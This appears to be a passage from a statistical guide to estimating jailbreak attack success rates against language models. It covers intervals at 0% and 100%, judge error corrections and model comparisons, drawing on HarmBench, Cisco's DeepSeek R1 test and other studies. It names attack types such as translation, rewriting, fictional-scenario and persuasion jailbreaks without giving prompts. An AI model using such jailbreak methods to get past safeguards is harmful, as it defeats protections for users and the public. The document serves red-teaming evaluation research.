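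The 50 successes are evidence about requests unlike HarmBench's only if the tester assumes that the attack works about as well on those requests. Benchmarks differ in ways that could make this false. Mazeika and colleagues filtered out requests that many people would make for innocent reasons. One of them also took 20 requests from each of three sources and spent ten minutes searching the web for an answer to each. The answers were online for 50% of the AdvBench requests and 55% of those from MaliciousInstruct, but for none of the HarmBench requests with background text. With only 20 requests, the upper limit for that 0% is still about 17%. ASRs were considerably higher on the requests with background text than on the others, so a benchmark with more such requests would make the same models look less safe.

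### Families of similar requests

Near-duplicate requests carry less information than unrelated ones. If they come in families of m requests, the variance of the measured rate grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the design effect. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, is 0 if two requests from the same family are no more likely to have the same outcome than two from different families, and 1 if each family succeeds or fails as a whole.

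If 50 requests come from ten families of five and the within-family correlation ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The average over the 50 requests is then about as precise as an average over 16.7 independent ones.

The design effect does not justify using the effective sample size of 16.7 in the exact interval. If all 50 attacks succeed, this substitution gives a one-sided lower bound of 0.05^(1/16.7), or 83.5%. But the exact bound depends on the probability of a perfect score, and the design effect describes only the variance of an average, which does not determine that probability alone. The exact method also requires a whole number of independent trials.

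A beta-binomial model calculates the probability of a perfect score directly. It gives each family its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution with mean p, and treats the requests within a family as independent once that rate is fixed. The chance that all m requests in a family succeed is the product, for j from 0 to m − 1, of

[p(1 − ρ) + jρ] / [(1 − ρ) + jρ].

When ρ is 0.5 and m is 5, the product is p(p + 1)(p + 2)(p + 3)(p + 4)/120. The chance that all ten families succeed is this product raised to the tenth power. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives 87.4%, about four percentage points above the figure from the shrunken sample.

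| Correlation within families (ρ) | Lower bound from shrunken sample | Lower bound from beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| 0.1 | 92.0% | 93.0% |
| 0.3 | 87.7% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 83.5% | 87.4% |
| 1 | 74.1% | 74.1% |

The main difficulty with either method is that the tester cannot estimate ρ from a perfect score, because the variation between families and the variation within them are both zero and their ratio is undefined. Software that reports a correlation of zero in this case would give a bound of 94.2%, which treats near-duplicates as independent prompts. The tester has to take ρ from results on other models or attacks, or show the bound for several values of ρ, as in the table.

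If the sample is truly random, the hypergeometric bound of 21 resistant requests out of 400 holds even if many of the requests are similar. Similarity becomes a problem when the tester wants to generalise the attack success rate beyond these 400 requests, because a benchmark built from families of similar requests contains fewer distinct ideas than requests.

Repeated attempts at one request also form a family. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) tested four models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, mostly with ten repeats per task. On most tasks, the models either passed every time or failed every time. A beta-binomial model fitted these results better than a binomial one, which predicts more tasks with intermediate success rates.

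### Rates for single categories

Splitting 50 prompts by category creates much smaller samples. In Cisco's published results by category, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reportedly had an ASR of 87.5% on cybercrime, compared with 36% overall.

The attack on Claude succeeded on 87.5%, or seven eighths, of the cybercrime prompts, so the number of these prompts must be a multiple of eight. It cannot be 24 or more, because that would require at least 21 successes and the attack had only 18 across all categories. The result was therefore either 7 out of 8 or 14 out of 16. The first is more likely, because 50 prompts spread over six categories average about eight each.

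The exact 95% interval for 7 out of 8 is 47% to 99.7%, so the attack might work on half of such cybercrime requests or on nearly all of them. For 14 out of 16, the interval would be 62% to 98%. Even 8 out of 8 has a two-sided lower limit of only 63%, so R1's 100% in the same category is not much more informative.

The data suggest that Claude was weaker on cybercrime than elsewhere. Attacks succeeded on 7 of the 8 cybercrime prompts and 11 of the other 42 (26%). If the 18 successes had been spread at random over the 50 prompts, the chance of at least seven falling on cybercrime prompts would have been about 0.2%. Allowing for the fact that any of six categories could have stood out raises this to about 1%. A real difference is also plausible because Mazeika and colleagues found that individual models' ASRs varied a good deal across categories, even though the average ASRs were similar.

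A table of six models and six categories has 36 rates, most of them based on a handful of prompts, and readers naturally pick out the most extreme. That rate is likely to be extreme partly by chance, so a repeat with new prompts would probably bring it closer to the model's other rates.

Larger tests have the same problem when testers divide them finely enough. Conley and Chang recommend that companies publish ASRs by type of attack and hold back a release if certain content types get worse. With their 2,006 prompts, the confidence interval for an overall rate near 50% has a half-width of about two percentage points. If the prompts were split evenly into 20 groups, each group's half-width would be about ten points. A threshold set for the overall rate would flag many groups whose true rate had not changed.

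### Mixed models

A mixed model analyses all the requests and all the tested models together. It works with log-odds, or logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), which turn probabilities between 0 and 1 into numbers of any size. A simple version for attacks is

logit(pᵢⱼ) = θᵢ + bⱼ,

where θᵢ describes how vulnerable model i is and bⱼ describes how easily request j succeeds. The analyst estimates each θᵢ separately but treats the bⱼ as random draws from a bell curve, because the requests stand for a larger population. Statisticians call θ a fixed effect and b a random effect, and a model with both is "mixed".

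Keller and colleagues applied mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. Their estimates of generalised accuracy were close to the simple averages but had narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, including the shape of the curve for b. That assumption is risky for attacks if, as with the GAIA tasks, some requests nearly always succeed and the rest almost never do.

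Converting the results back to percentages can also mislead. Suppose θ is 3 and the bⱼ have a standard deviation of 2. The attack's success rate on a typical request (b = 0) is 95.3%. The generalised rate, which is the average over all requests, is only about 87%, because hard requests lower the average more than easy ones raise it.

A mixed model can also show why two sets of requests have the same average. In an example from NIST, a group of models scored about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one made up of word problems about tables and the other asking whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, repeated attempts at the same question gave more consistent results, but scores varied more from question to question. In an attack test, the pattern from the table problems would mean that some requests reliably succeed and others reliably fail, while the pattern from the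 logic task would mean that retrying is likely to work.

On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult each question was for the models. People who write harmful requests may be equally poor at predicting which ones a model will refuse. If so, labelling requests "easy" and "hard" in advance would not ensure a balanced prompt set.

### Logistic estimates at 0% and 100%

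Ordinary logistic regression estimates θ by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the observed results most probable. For a model with 50 successes out of 50 and requests of equal difficulty, that probability is

[1/(1 + e^(−θ))]^50.

The probability that every attack on a model succeeds is 9% at θ = 3, 71% at θ = 5 and 99.8% at θ = 10. A larger θ always fits slightly better, so θ has no finite maximum likelihood estimate. If no attack succeeds, a lower θ always fits better, and the estimate goes to minus infinity.

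Software usually stops at some finite value of θ and reports it. If it stops at θ = 10, the standard error is about 21 and the 95% interval runs from −31 to 51, which is practically 0% to 100% when converted to a success rate. The textbook interval for the same 50 successes has zero width. Both intervals rely on a bell-curve approximation that breaks down when all the outcomes are the same.

This also happens with large tests. Stanford's AIMS lab fitted a model of this type, called a Rasch model, to the responses of 81 language models to HarmBench's 400 text requests. One of the 81 got the same verdict on every request, so its θ has no finite estimate, and the lab's chart places it at the edge. The Rasch model otherwise fit well. When the lab held back a fifth of the 32,400 verdicts, it ranked a random safe response above a random unsafe one 92% of the time.

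A prior solves the problem because it makes very large values of θ improbable before the test. Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute use a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the log-odds scale for the overall average in their models. They describe such priors as mildly informative. If a tester put the same prior directly on one model's θ, 50 successes out of 50 would give a 95% credible interval of about 87% to 98%.

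That interval is finite and looks sensible, but it excludes every rate above 98%, whereas the exact interval runs from 92.9% to 100%. The prior causes this by putting 95% of its probability between 12% and 88%, which leaves little for attacks that nearly always work. A tester who expects scores near 0% or 100% needs a wider prior.

### Pooling information across models and categories

In a hierarchical model, the data determine much of the prior. Each tested model's or category's rate comes from a common distribution, which the analysis estimates together with the individual rates. The estimate for a group with few results therefore also uses information from the other groups, which statisticians call partial pooling. Luettgau and colleagues designed the software package HiBayES for this kind of analysis on small tests, including those with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation.

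In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Averaging all the answers gives about 78%, because most of the questions are about reasoning. A hierarchical model puts overall performance about midway between the two subjects. Likewise, an overall attack success rate gives the most weight to the category of harm with the most prompts, unless the tester chooses different weights.

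Luettgau and colleagues also argue that conventional error bars are too narrow, but their example does not show this. They compare bars of one standard error with 95% intervals, which would be about twice as wide even if the two methods agreed. A conventional 95% interval for the coding questions is 44% to 50%, and theirs is 44% to 49%. Pooling hardly affects the results because each group has more than a thousand questions.

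It has a large effect on eight prompts. A simple version of pooling adds k imaginary prompts at the common rate μ, so the estimate becomes

(X + kμ)/(n + k).

With Claude's overall 36% as the common rate, the estimate for cybercrime, where 7 of 8 attacks succeeded, is 77% if k is 2, 62% if k is 8 and 43% if k is 50. The right k depends on how much the categories' true rates differ. If they differ little, k should be large, because an extreme observed rate is then mostly luck.

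The same formula shows when pooling distorts a boundary result. In the Cisco test, the four other models with exact figures had ASRs of 96%, 86%, 36% and 26%. Fitting a Beta distribution to their mean and variance gives a k of about 1, so R1's 50 out of 50 becomes an estimate of 99.3%. The models differ so much that their results provide almost no information about R1. If the other models had all scored close to 30%, with a standard deviation of five percentage points, k would be 83, and a model on which all 50 attacks succeeded would get an estimate of 56%. A full hierarchical analysis would include the extreme model when estimating the spread, which would reduce the shift toward the other models' mean but not eliminate it.

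Pooling therefore makes the least safe model in a comparison look safer and the safest model look less safe. It may improve the estimates on average but still be the wrong choice for a buyer who wants to know about one unusual model.

The prior on the spread between models can affect the result as much as the data. When Luettgau and colleagues compared two models, their prior for the standard deviation between models had a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, or about 2.5 percentage points for rates near 50%. They had thousands of questions, enough to outweigh this prior, and their estimates for one coding benchmark still came out about 13 points apart. In the Cisco test, the log-odds of 26% and 96% differ by 4.2. With only 50 prompts per model, a prior that tight would pull the models' estimated rates noticeably towards each other, moving the 100% and the 26% the most.

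## How the judge changes the result

Confidence intervals and mixed models assume the judge's verdicts are correct. But a judge can miss a successful attack or count a failed one as a success. These errors can move an attack success rate (ASR) much further than sampling error does. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026), four automated judges scored the same 596 responses, and the share they labelled as successes ranged from 3% to 53%.

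### Sensitivity, specificity and precision

Gao's responses came from a set that the HarmBench team had assembled to validate its own classifier, a language model trained specifically to judge attacks. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao treated the majority verdict as the truth. The results for the HarmBench classifier imply these counts:

| | Judge says success | Judge says failure | Total |
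|---|---|---|---|
| People say success | 263 | 7 | 270 |
| People say failure | 52 | 274 | 326 |
| Total | 315 | 281 | 596 |

- **Sensitivity** is the share of true successes that the judge labels as successes, here 263/270, or 97.4%. Machine learning papers usually call it recall.
- **Specificity** is the share of true failures that the judge labels as failures, here 274/326, or 84.0%. The other 16.0% is the false-alarm rate.
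- **Precision** is the share of flagged responses (those the judge labels as successes) that really are successes, here 263/315, or 83.5%.

The other three judges were small general-purpose models. Gao gave each a short instruction asking whether the response complied with the harmful request.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | Share labelled as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (majority) | – | – | – | 45.3% |
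| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 84.0% | 83.5% | 52.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 87.4% | 81.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 99.1% | 94.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 99.4% | 88.9% | 3.0% |

A tester who looked only at precision would choose Qwen2.5-7B, which missed more than four fifths of the real successes. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the general-purpose models, because Gao did not tune their instructions and the responses came from the classifier's own validation set. Larger models may also do better.

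### From the true rate to the observed rate

Let p be the true success rate and r the rate that the judge reports on average. Flagged responses are either true successes that the judge catches or failures that set off a false alarm, so

r = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p),

where Se is the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Collecting the terms in p gives r = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × p, and solving for p gives

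p = (r + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. If half of all attacks succeed, the measured success rate averages 52.5%, which is close to the true rate. It averages 10% if none succeed and 95% if all do. Lee and colleagues show that the error changes direction at a true success rate of (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp), which is 67% for this judge. The judge overestimates the success rate below that point and underestimates it above.

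### Why the correction fails at 0% and 100%

The average rate this judge reports must lie between 10% and 95%. The formula turns anything outside that range into an impossible success rate. An observed 100% becomes

(1 + 0.90 − 1)/0.85 = 106%,

and an observed 0% becomes

(0 + 0.90 − 1)/0.85 = −12%.

Scores from small samples can fall outside the range by luck. If every attack succeeds, this judge scores 50 out of 50 in 7.7% of tests. A score of 0 out of 50 is harder to explain by luck, because it occurs in only 0.5% of tests even when every attack fails. A tester who sees this score should suspect that the 90% specificity doesn't apply to these responses. For example, the specificity may have been measured on a labelled set full of borderline answers, while the tested model gave plain refusals. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*,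 likewise treat impossible estimates as a possible sign that the validation data don't carry over to the main study.

The correction also magnifies sampling error, because it divides by Se + Sp − 1, called Youden's J. The effect is small for the example judge, whose J is 0.85. For Qwen2.5-3B in Gao's study, J is only 0.053, so one extra flagged response out of 50 would raise the corrected rate by 38 percentage points. When J is 0, the judge flags successes and failures at the same rate, so no formula can recover the true rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends checking and reporting J before relying on any corrected figure.

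### Zero out of 50 with an imperfect judge

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 30% and never flags a failed attack. If it flags none of 50 responses, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on r, the rate of flagged responses, is 5.8%. Since r is 0.30 times the true success rate p, the upper bound on p is 5.8%/0.30, or about 19%. At that rate, about ten of 50 attacks would succeed on average, and the judge would miss all the successes in 5% of tests.

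To account for successful attacks that the judge misses, the tester can divide the upper bound on the success rate by the judge's sensitivity. The result remains valid if the judge also raises false alarms, because these make a score of zero less likely. With the sensitivities from Gao's study, the bound for a score of 0 out of 50 is 33% when Qwen2.5-7B is the judge and 98% when Qwen2.5-3B is. A score of zero from the 3B model is therefore compatible with an attack that nearly always works.

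False alarms cause the opposite problem. If a judge has a false-alarm rate of 2% and the model never gives harmful help, the chance of recording 0 successes in 50 prompts is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. The other 64% of tests show at least one success. The exact interval for any count above zero starts above 0%, so it excludes the true rate of 0% in all of those tests. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true rate in only 36% of tests.

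The same perfect model is even less likely to score 0% on a larger prompt set. With 400 requests, it would do so about once in 3,000 tests, and the judge would wrongly flag eight responses on average. Reading eight responses takes a few minutes and is worth doing before reporting that the model failed on 2% of requests.

A judge that flags every response reports 100% for any model. For a judge with perfect sensitivity and a false-alarm rate f, the lower bound on the true rate after 50 out of 50 is (94.2% − f)/(1 − f). This is 93.5% if f is 10%, 88% if f is 50% and 42% if f is 90%. A score of 100% is therefore still good evidence of a high true rate when the false-alarm rate is moderate, but not when the judge flags almost everything. Missed successes matter less here, because a judge with low sensitivity would rarely flag all 50 responses. In Cisco's test of DeepSeek R1, people checked the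 jailbreaks, which guards against false alarms, the more serious error for a score of 100%.

Error rates also vary by subject. *AI Security Leaderboard* compared its automated judge with human labels on 600 responses. The judge missed 23.6% of true jailbreaks overall, 33% in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. Its false-alarm rate was 7.6% for chemical threats and below 3% in every other domain. For a score of 0 out of the leaderboard's 36 prompts in a domain, the upper bound is 8.0% with a perfect judge, 9.0% with the cybersecurity miss rate, and 11.9% with the biology miss rate.

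### Estimates that stay between 0% and 100%

Epidemiologists encountered these problems first. In *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) criticized the Rogan–Gladen estimate because it is often negative and because its users treat sensitivity and specificity as known when both are estimates. Three of the four interval methods in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* also treat them as known.

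The simplest fix for a negative estimate is to replace it with 0%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this in a study where a model judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. Its interval came from resampling the data together with the judge's sensitivity and specificity, so uncertainty about the judge made the interval wider. This method does not work for a score of 0 out of 50. Every resample also has a score of zero, so every corrected rate is zero or negative, and after the replacement the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

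Lee and colleagues use a formula instead. If people have labelled m₁ true successes and m₀ true failures for calibrating the judge, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ r(1 − r)/n + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

The first term is ordinary sampling error in the n test responses. The second comes from uncertainty about sensitivity and the third from uncertainty about specificity. When p is near 0%, the second term almost vanishes and the third can be the largest. Edwards and colleagues give a medical example in which 12 of 225 people (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance came from uncertainty about specificity, which researchers had estimated from only 32 uninfected people. A tester who expects an ASR near 0% should therefore use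 most of the human labels on failed attacks.

To build the interval, Lee and colleagues add a few imaginary results to each count, as in the Agresti–Coull method, and cut the interval off at 0% and 100%. In simulations with 1,000 test responses and 200 human labels, the interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at every rate they tried. The uncorrected interval almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values.

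Their interval can still mislead when the score is 0% or 100%. Suppose the example judge's error rates were estimated from 100 labelled successes and 100 labelled failures, and it classified 95 of the successes and 90 of the failures correctly. The table compares three 95% intervals for this case.

| Method | 50 out of 50 | 0 out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, ignoring judge errors | 92.9% to 100% | 0% to 7.1% |
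| Lee and colleagues' formula | 95.0% to 100% | 0% to 0.4% |
| Bayesian, uniform priors | 92.1% to 99.94% | 0.05% to 7.5% |

An upper limit of 0.4% from 50 requests is far too low. Even with a perfect judge, the exact method would need nearly 1,000 requests without a success to reach it. The formula subtracts the roughly five false alarms expected in 50 responses, even though none occurred. This error barely affects the formula's average coverage, because a judge with a 10% false-alarm rate would almost never produce a score of zero, but the limit is still misleading for a tester who gets that score.

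The Bayesian method estimates the success rate and both of the judge's error rates together. When the judge flags no responses, the estimated false-alarm rate falls, from about 11% to 7% in this example, so the method subtracts less for false alarms that didn't occur. Its upper limit on the success rate is slightly above the 7.0% that a uniform prior gives with a perfect judge, which is reasonable for a judge that misses a few successes.

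*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses constrained maximum likelihood, which finds the combination of success rate, judge sensitivity and judge false-alarm rate that makes the observed data most probable. The success rate must lie between 0% and 100%, and the judge's error rates must lie inside a 75% credible interval from the human labels. This cut the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all responses alike, but it introduces some bias if the true error rates lie outside the allowed range.

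Developers may only want to know whether the success rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit into a rate of flagged responses, then lowers it to allow for uncertainty about the judge. For a 5% limit and the example judge, the converted limit is 14.25%. After the allowance, the model passes if the judge flags at most two responses in 50. With a perfect judge, even 0 out of 50 would not establish a rate below 5%, since the one-sided bound is 5.8%. The worse judge makes the test easier to pass because the method again assumes that the judge will raise some false alarms. The method was designed for large judge-labelled sets, but the result still depends on the false-alarm rate being right.

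### Combining human and judge labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge without estimating its sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the responses, and the tester subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from its overall rate:

estimate = judge's rate on the test set − average of (judge's label − human label) on the labelled sample.

Suppose the judge flags 40 of 400 responses, or 10%, as successful attacks. On another 50 responses from the same test, it flags six, while people find four successes. The judge overcounted by two in 50, or four percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 6%.

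PPI++ refines PPI by multiplying the judge's contribution by a weight. A weight of 0 uses only the human labels, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that ordinary PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. They also proved that, for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any method of this general kind can be.

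PPI needs the labelled responses to resemble the test responses. Suppose the example judge's labelled sample comes from an older test in which half the attacks succeeded. On that sample, the judge overcounts successes by 2.5 percentage points. If no attacks succeed in the new test, the judge flags 10% of responses, and PPI subtracts 2.5 points to give 7.5%. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives 0%, because it needs only the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in both tests. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. PPI is the better choice when people can label a random sample of the test itself.

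Neither method solves the problem of a zero score. If neither the judge nor the human labelers find a successful attack, every term in the PPI estimate is zero, and the usual interval has no width. Arawjo set a minimum of 15 human labels for using PPI in evalstats, partly because PPI can do worse than the human labels alone when there are few of them. Fifteen attacks that people confirmed as failed are, on their own, compatible with a success rate of up to 18%.

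When the true success rate is near 0% or 100%, estimating it directly from human labels is often better than using a judge. Lee and colleagues compared using a fixed number of human labels to calibrate a judge, which then scores an unlimited number of responses, with using the same number to estimate the success rate directly. Even when the judge has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the direct estimate has lower variance if the true rate is below about 6% or above about 94%. In a test with 50 requests and one response each, people can read all 50 responses.

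### How accurate judges are on real attacks

The HarmBench classifier did well in Gao's study and badly in a larger one. In the larger study, *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) ran five kinds of attack on four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests. A first judge screened the responses, and people then rated 6,642 of those it flagged from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 themselves and hired labellers for the rest.

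People rated 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful and 5,205 harmless, so the first judge's precision on these responses was about 22%. The paper reverses the percentages, giving 78% for harmful and 22% for harmless, but it also reports that the number of responses falls as the rating rises, which is only consistent with the harmful group being the smaller one.

The team then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges did only slightly better on average. The HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to unaltered requests and 58% on a larger Gemma model's. Judges also tended to make the same mistakes, so combining their verdicts did not fix the problem.

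The way the team selected responses explains part of this result. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and the first judge flags 80 of these and 90 of the harmless ones. A second judge that always agrees with the first is right on 890 of the 1,000 responses. But on a sample of flagged responses that is half harmful, it calls everything harmful and is right only 50% of the time. The study is therefore good evidence about the responses that decide a high ASR, but it does not measure a judge's accuracy on a whole test. It also cannot measure how many successes the first judge missed, because nobody labelled the responses that judge did not flag.

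Mu (2026) found much better performance in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, which compared six judges on two human-labelled sets of 400 and 330 responses. The best judge, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. It was 92.3% accurate on the first set and 95.2% on the second, with false-alarm rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. The second set contains no refusals, so easy-to-judge refusals cannot explain the accuracy on that set. The JADES team also made the first set, which may have helped JADES on that set but not on the second.

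A judge with high accuracy can still have poor precision. On the second set, where only 73 of the 330 responses were successes, the JailbreakBench judge had an accuracy of 85.5% but a precision of 64.7%, so more than a third of the responses it labeled as successes were not.

A judge's error rates on one model's answers may not apply to another's. Fiedler had a judge mark answers to biology questions from two models, and the judge's J was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Applying one set of error rates to both models in this case study led to the confident conclusion that the less accurate model was better.

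### Keyword rules and model judges

Judges sometimes disagree because they define success differently. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small models with 50 AdvBench requests each, and scored the results in three ways. They used the refusal-phrase rule and the language-model judge (Qwen3-30B) from their repeated test of Llama 2, and a classifier trained on human preferences, which scored how risky a response was.

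An attack that translates requests into other languages succeeded in 144 of 150 cases under the keyword rule (96.0%), 94 under the classifier (62.7%) and 4 under the model judge (2.7%). It ranked first of the eight attacks under the keyword rule and the classifier, and last under the model judge. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 responses chosen for scoring just translated the request back into English. These responses contained no refusal but didn't help the attacker.

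Each way of scoring also produced perfect or zero scores that another contradicted:

| Attack | Target model | Keyword rule | Classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Vicuna-7B | 100% | 80% | 6% |
| Rewriting | Qwen3-8B | 100% | 8% | 4% |
| Fictional scenario | Qwen3-8B | 72% | 0% | 50% |
| Persuasion | Vicuna-7B | 92% | 18% | 100% |

An exact confidence interval around the 100% for rewriting would start at 92.9%, far above the 4% from the model judge. The 100% estimates how often rewriting avoids a refusal, while the 4% estimates how often it gets useful help, which is much harder. The scoring procedures also differed in how they chose among several responses to a request.

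The model judge's verdicts are more plausible for the translation attack, but Nguyen and colleagues had not validated the judge against human labels. In the last row, the judge was also not independent of the attack, because the same Qwen3-30B model wrote the persuasive prompts. Those prompts may tend to elicit answers that this model rates as convincing.

### Why many attempts multiply false alarms

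When a request counts as a success if any of K attempts succeeds, the judge gets K chances to raise a false alarm. If each failed response has an independent probability f of being flagged, the formula for repeated attempts also gives the chance of at least one false alarm on a request:

1 − (1 − f)^K.

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate. With 50 attempts per request, the measured ASR would be 39.5% even if no attack succeeded.

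| False-alarm rate per response | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 5.8% | 5.8% | 45% | 95% | 99.7% |

The last row uses the false-alarm rate of the best judge on Mu's first set. The true figures are probably lower because real false alarms are not independent, since a model that gives nearly the same refusal every time will tend to get the same verdict. By contrast, the chance that the judge misses every success falls as the number of successful responses grows. If its verdicts are independent, a judge with a sensitivity of 30% has a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten successful responses to the same request.

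This is one reason why Llama 2's ASR over 100 responses per request was 100% under the keyword rule, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the model judge. Some of the responses that passed were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

Schwinn and colleagues found the same problem in an attack that tries random variations of a request, up to 10,000 times. On one model it had the highest reported ASR of the attacks they compared, but the lowest after they corrected for false alarms. Attacks that use a judge's score to guide their search can produce even more false alarms, because the search may favor responses that the judge wrongly flags. A tester should therefore measure the judge's error rates per request, after the whole search, and use a different judge for the final score.

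### Multiplying by precision

Gao corrects an ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, as do Schwinn and colleagues. The product, Se × p, is the share of all responses that the judge correctly flagged as successes. This removes false alarms but leaves out the successes the judge missed. The omission makes little difference for the HarmBench classifier in Gao's study, where the corrected ASR is 52.9% × 0.835 = 44.1%, close to the 45.3% that people found. For Qwen2.5-7B, the corrected ASR is 7.9%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 8.4%. Gao recommends that every paper report the corrected ASR alongside the raw one, but notes that the correction does not fix low sensitivity.

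Precision also changes with the true success rate. The HarmBench classifier's precision was 83.5% when 45% of responses were successes. If only 5% were successes, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of 24%, so most flagged responses would be false alarms. The measured ASR would be 20%, and multiplying it by 83.5% would give 16.7% instead of the true 5%.

Multiplying the score by the judge's precision doesn't help when the score is 0% or 100%. A score of 0% stays at 0%, however many successes the judge missed. With a precision of 83.5%, a score of 50 out of 50 becomes 83.5%, even if all 50 attacks succeeded.

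A tester who makes many attempts per request also needs to know the chance that at least one flagged response to that request is a real success. If the judge's precision is 22% and its errors are independent, that chance is 22% with one flagged response, 71% with five and 92% with ten. Schwinn and colleagues therefore suggest collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

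## Comparing two models when one scores 0% or 100%

DeepSeek R1 was the only model in Cisco's test on which all 50 attacks succeeded, but 48 succeeded on Llama 3.1. Sampling error can easily produce a gap that small. If the attack's true success rate were 98% on both models, the counts from two separate samples of 50 prompts would differ by at least two about a quarter of the time.

Determining whether two models differ requires a test of the difference itself. Most such tests produce a p-value, the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two true rates were equal. By convention, a difference is called statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

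### Why overlapping intervals do not show equality

Two models' success rates can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, so the common shortcut of calling the models equal when the intervals overlap is unreliable. For example, 50 of 50 attacks succeeded on R1 and 43 of 50 on GPT-4o. The 95% Wilson intervals are 92.9% to 100% for R1 and 73.8% to 93.0% for GPT-4o. These just overlap, but the p-value for the difference is about 0.012.

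If the two true rates were equal, R1's score would have to be too high by nearly the full margin of its interval, and GPT-4o's too low by nearly the full margin of its own. One error that large is unusual, and two in opposite directions are much rarer. If each interval extends w on either side of the observed rate, the intervals overlap until the gap between the rates reaches 2w. The margin of error for the difference is about √(w² + w²), or 1.41w, so any gap above 1.41w is significant, even if the intervals still overlap.

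*Performance of Cloud-Hosted Large Vision-Language Models on the Japanese National Examination* gives a Wilson interval for each model's accuracy, with a note that overlap between intervals is not a formal comparison of the models.

### Fisher's exact test for separate samples

Suppose R1 and Llama were each tested on their own random sample of 50 prompts. Of the 100 results, 98 are successes and two are failures. Fisher's exact test treats these totals as fixed and calculates the probability of each possible split of the two failures between the models, assuming the attack works equally well on both.

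The chance that the first failure falls among Llama's 50 results is 50/100. The chance that the second does too is 49/99, because 49 of the remaining 99 results are Llama's. The product is 24.7%. Two failures for R1 and none for Llama would be just as extreme, so the two-sided p-value is twice 24.7%, or about 0.49. The data therefore provide almost no evidence that the attack works better on R1 than on Llama.

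GPT-4o had seven failures, and the chance that all seven fall on its side is

50/100 × 49/99 × … × 44/94 = 0.62%,

which gives a p-value of about 0.012. For o1-preview, with 13 successes and 37 failures, the p-value is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. Sampling error cannot explain that gap, although an attack that happened to suit R1 better could.

### McNemar's test for shared prompts

If both models faced the same 50 prompts, the results are paired, and the McNemar test replaces Fisher's test. It uses only the discordant pairs, meaning the prompts where the two results differ, because prompts where the attack succeeded against both models or failed against both do not show which model is weaker.

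Let b be the number of prompts on which the attack succeeded only against the first model, and c the number on which it succeeded only against the second. If the attack works equally well on both, each discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. When b is larger than c, the exact two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × [C(b + c, 0) + C(b + c, 1) + … + C(b + c, c)] / 2^(b + c).

A reader usually cannot calculate this p-value from published totals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 18 successes and o1-preview had 13, so b − c is 5, but b could be anything from 5 to 18. The p-value is 0.06 if every prompt that worked on o1-preview also worked on Claude, and 0.47 if none did.

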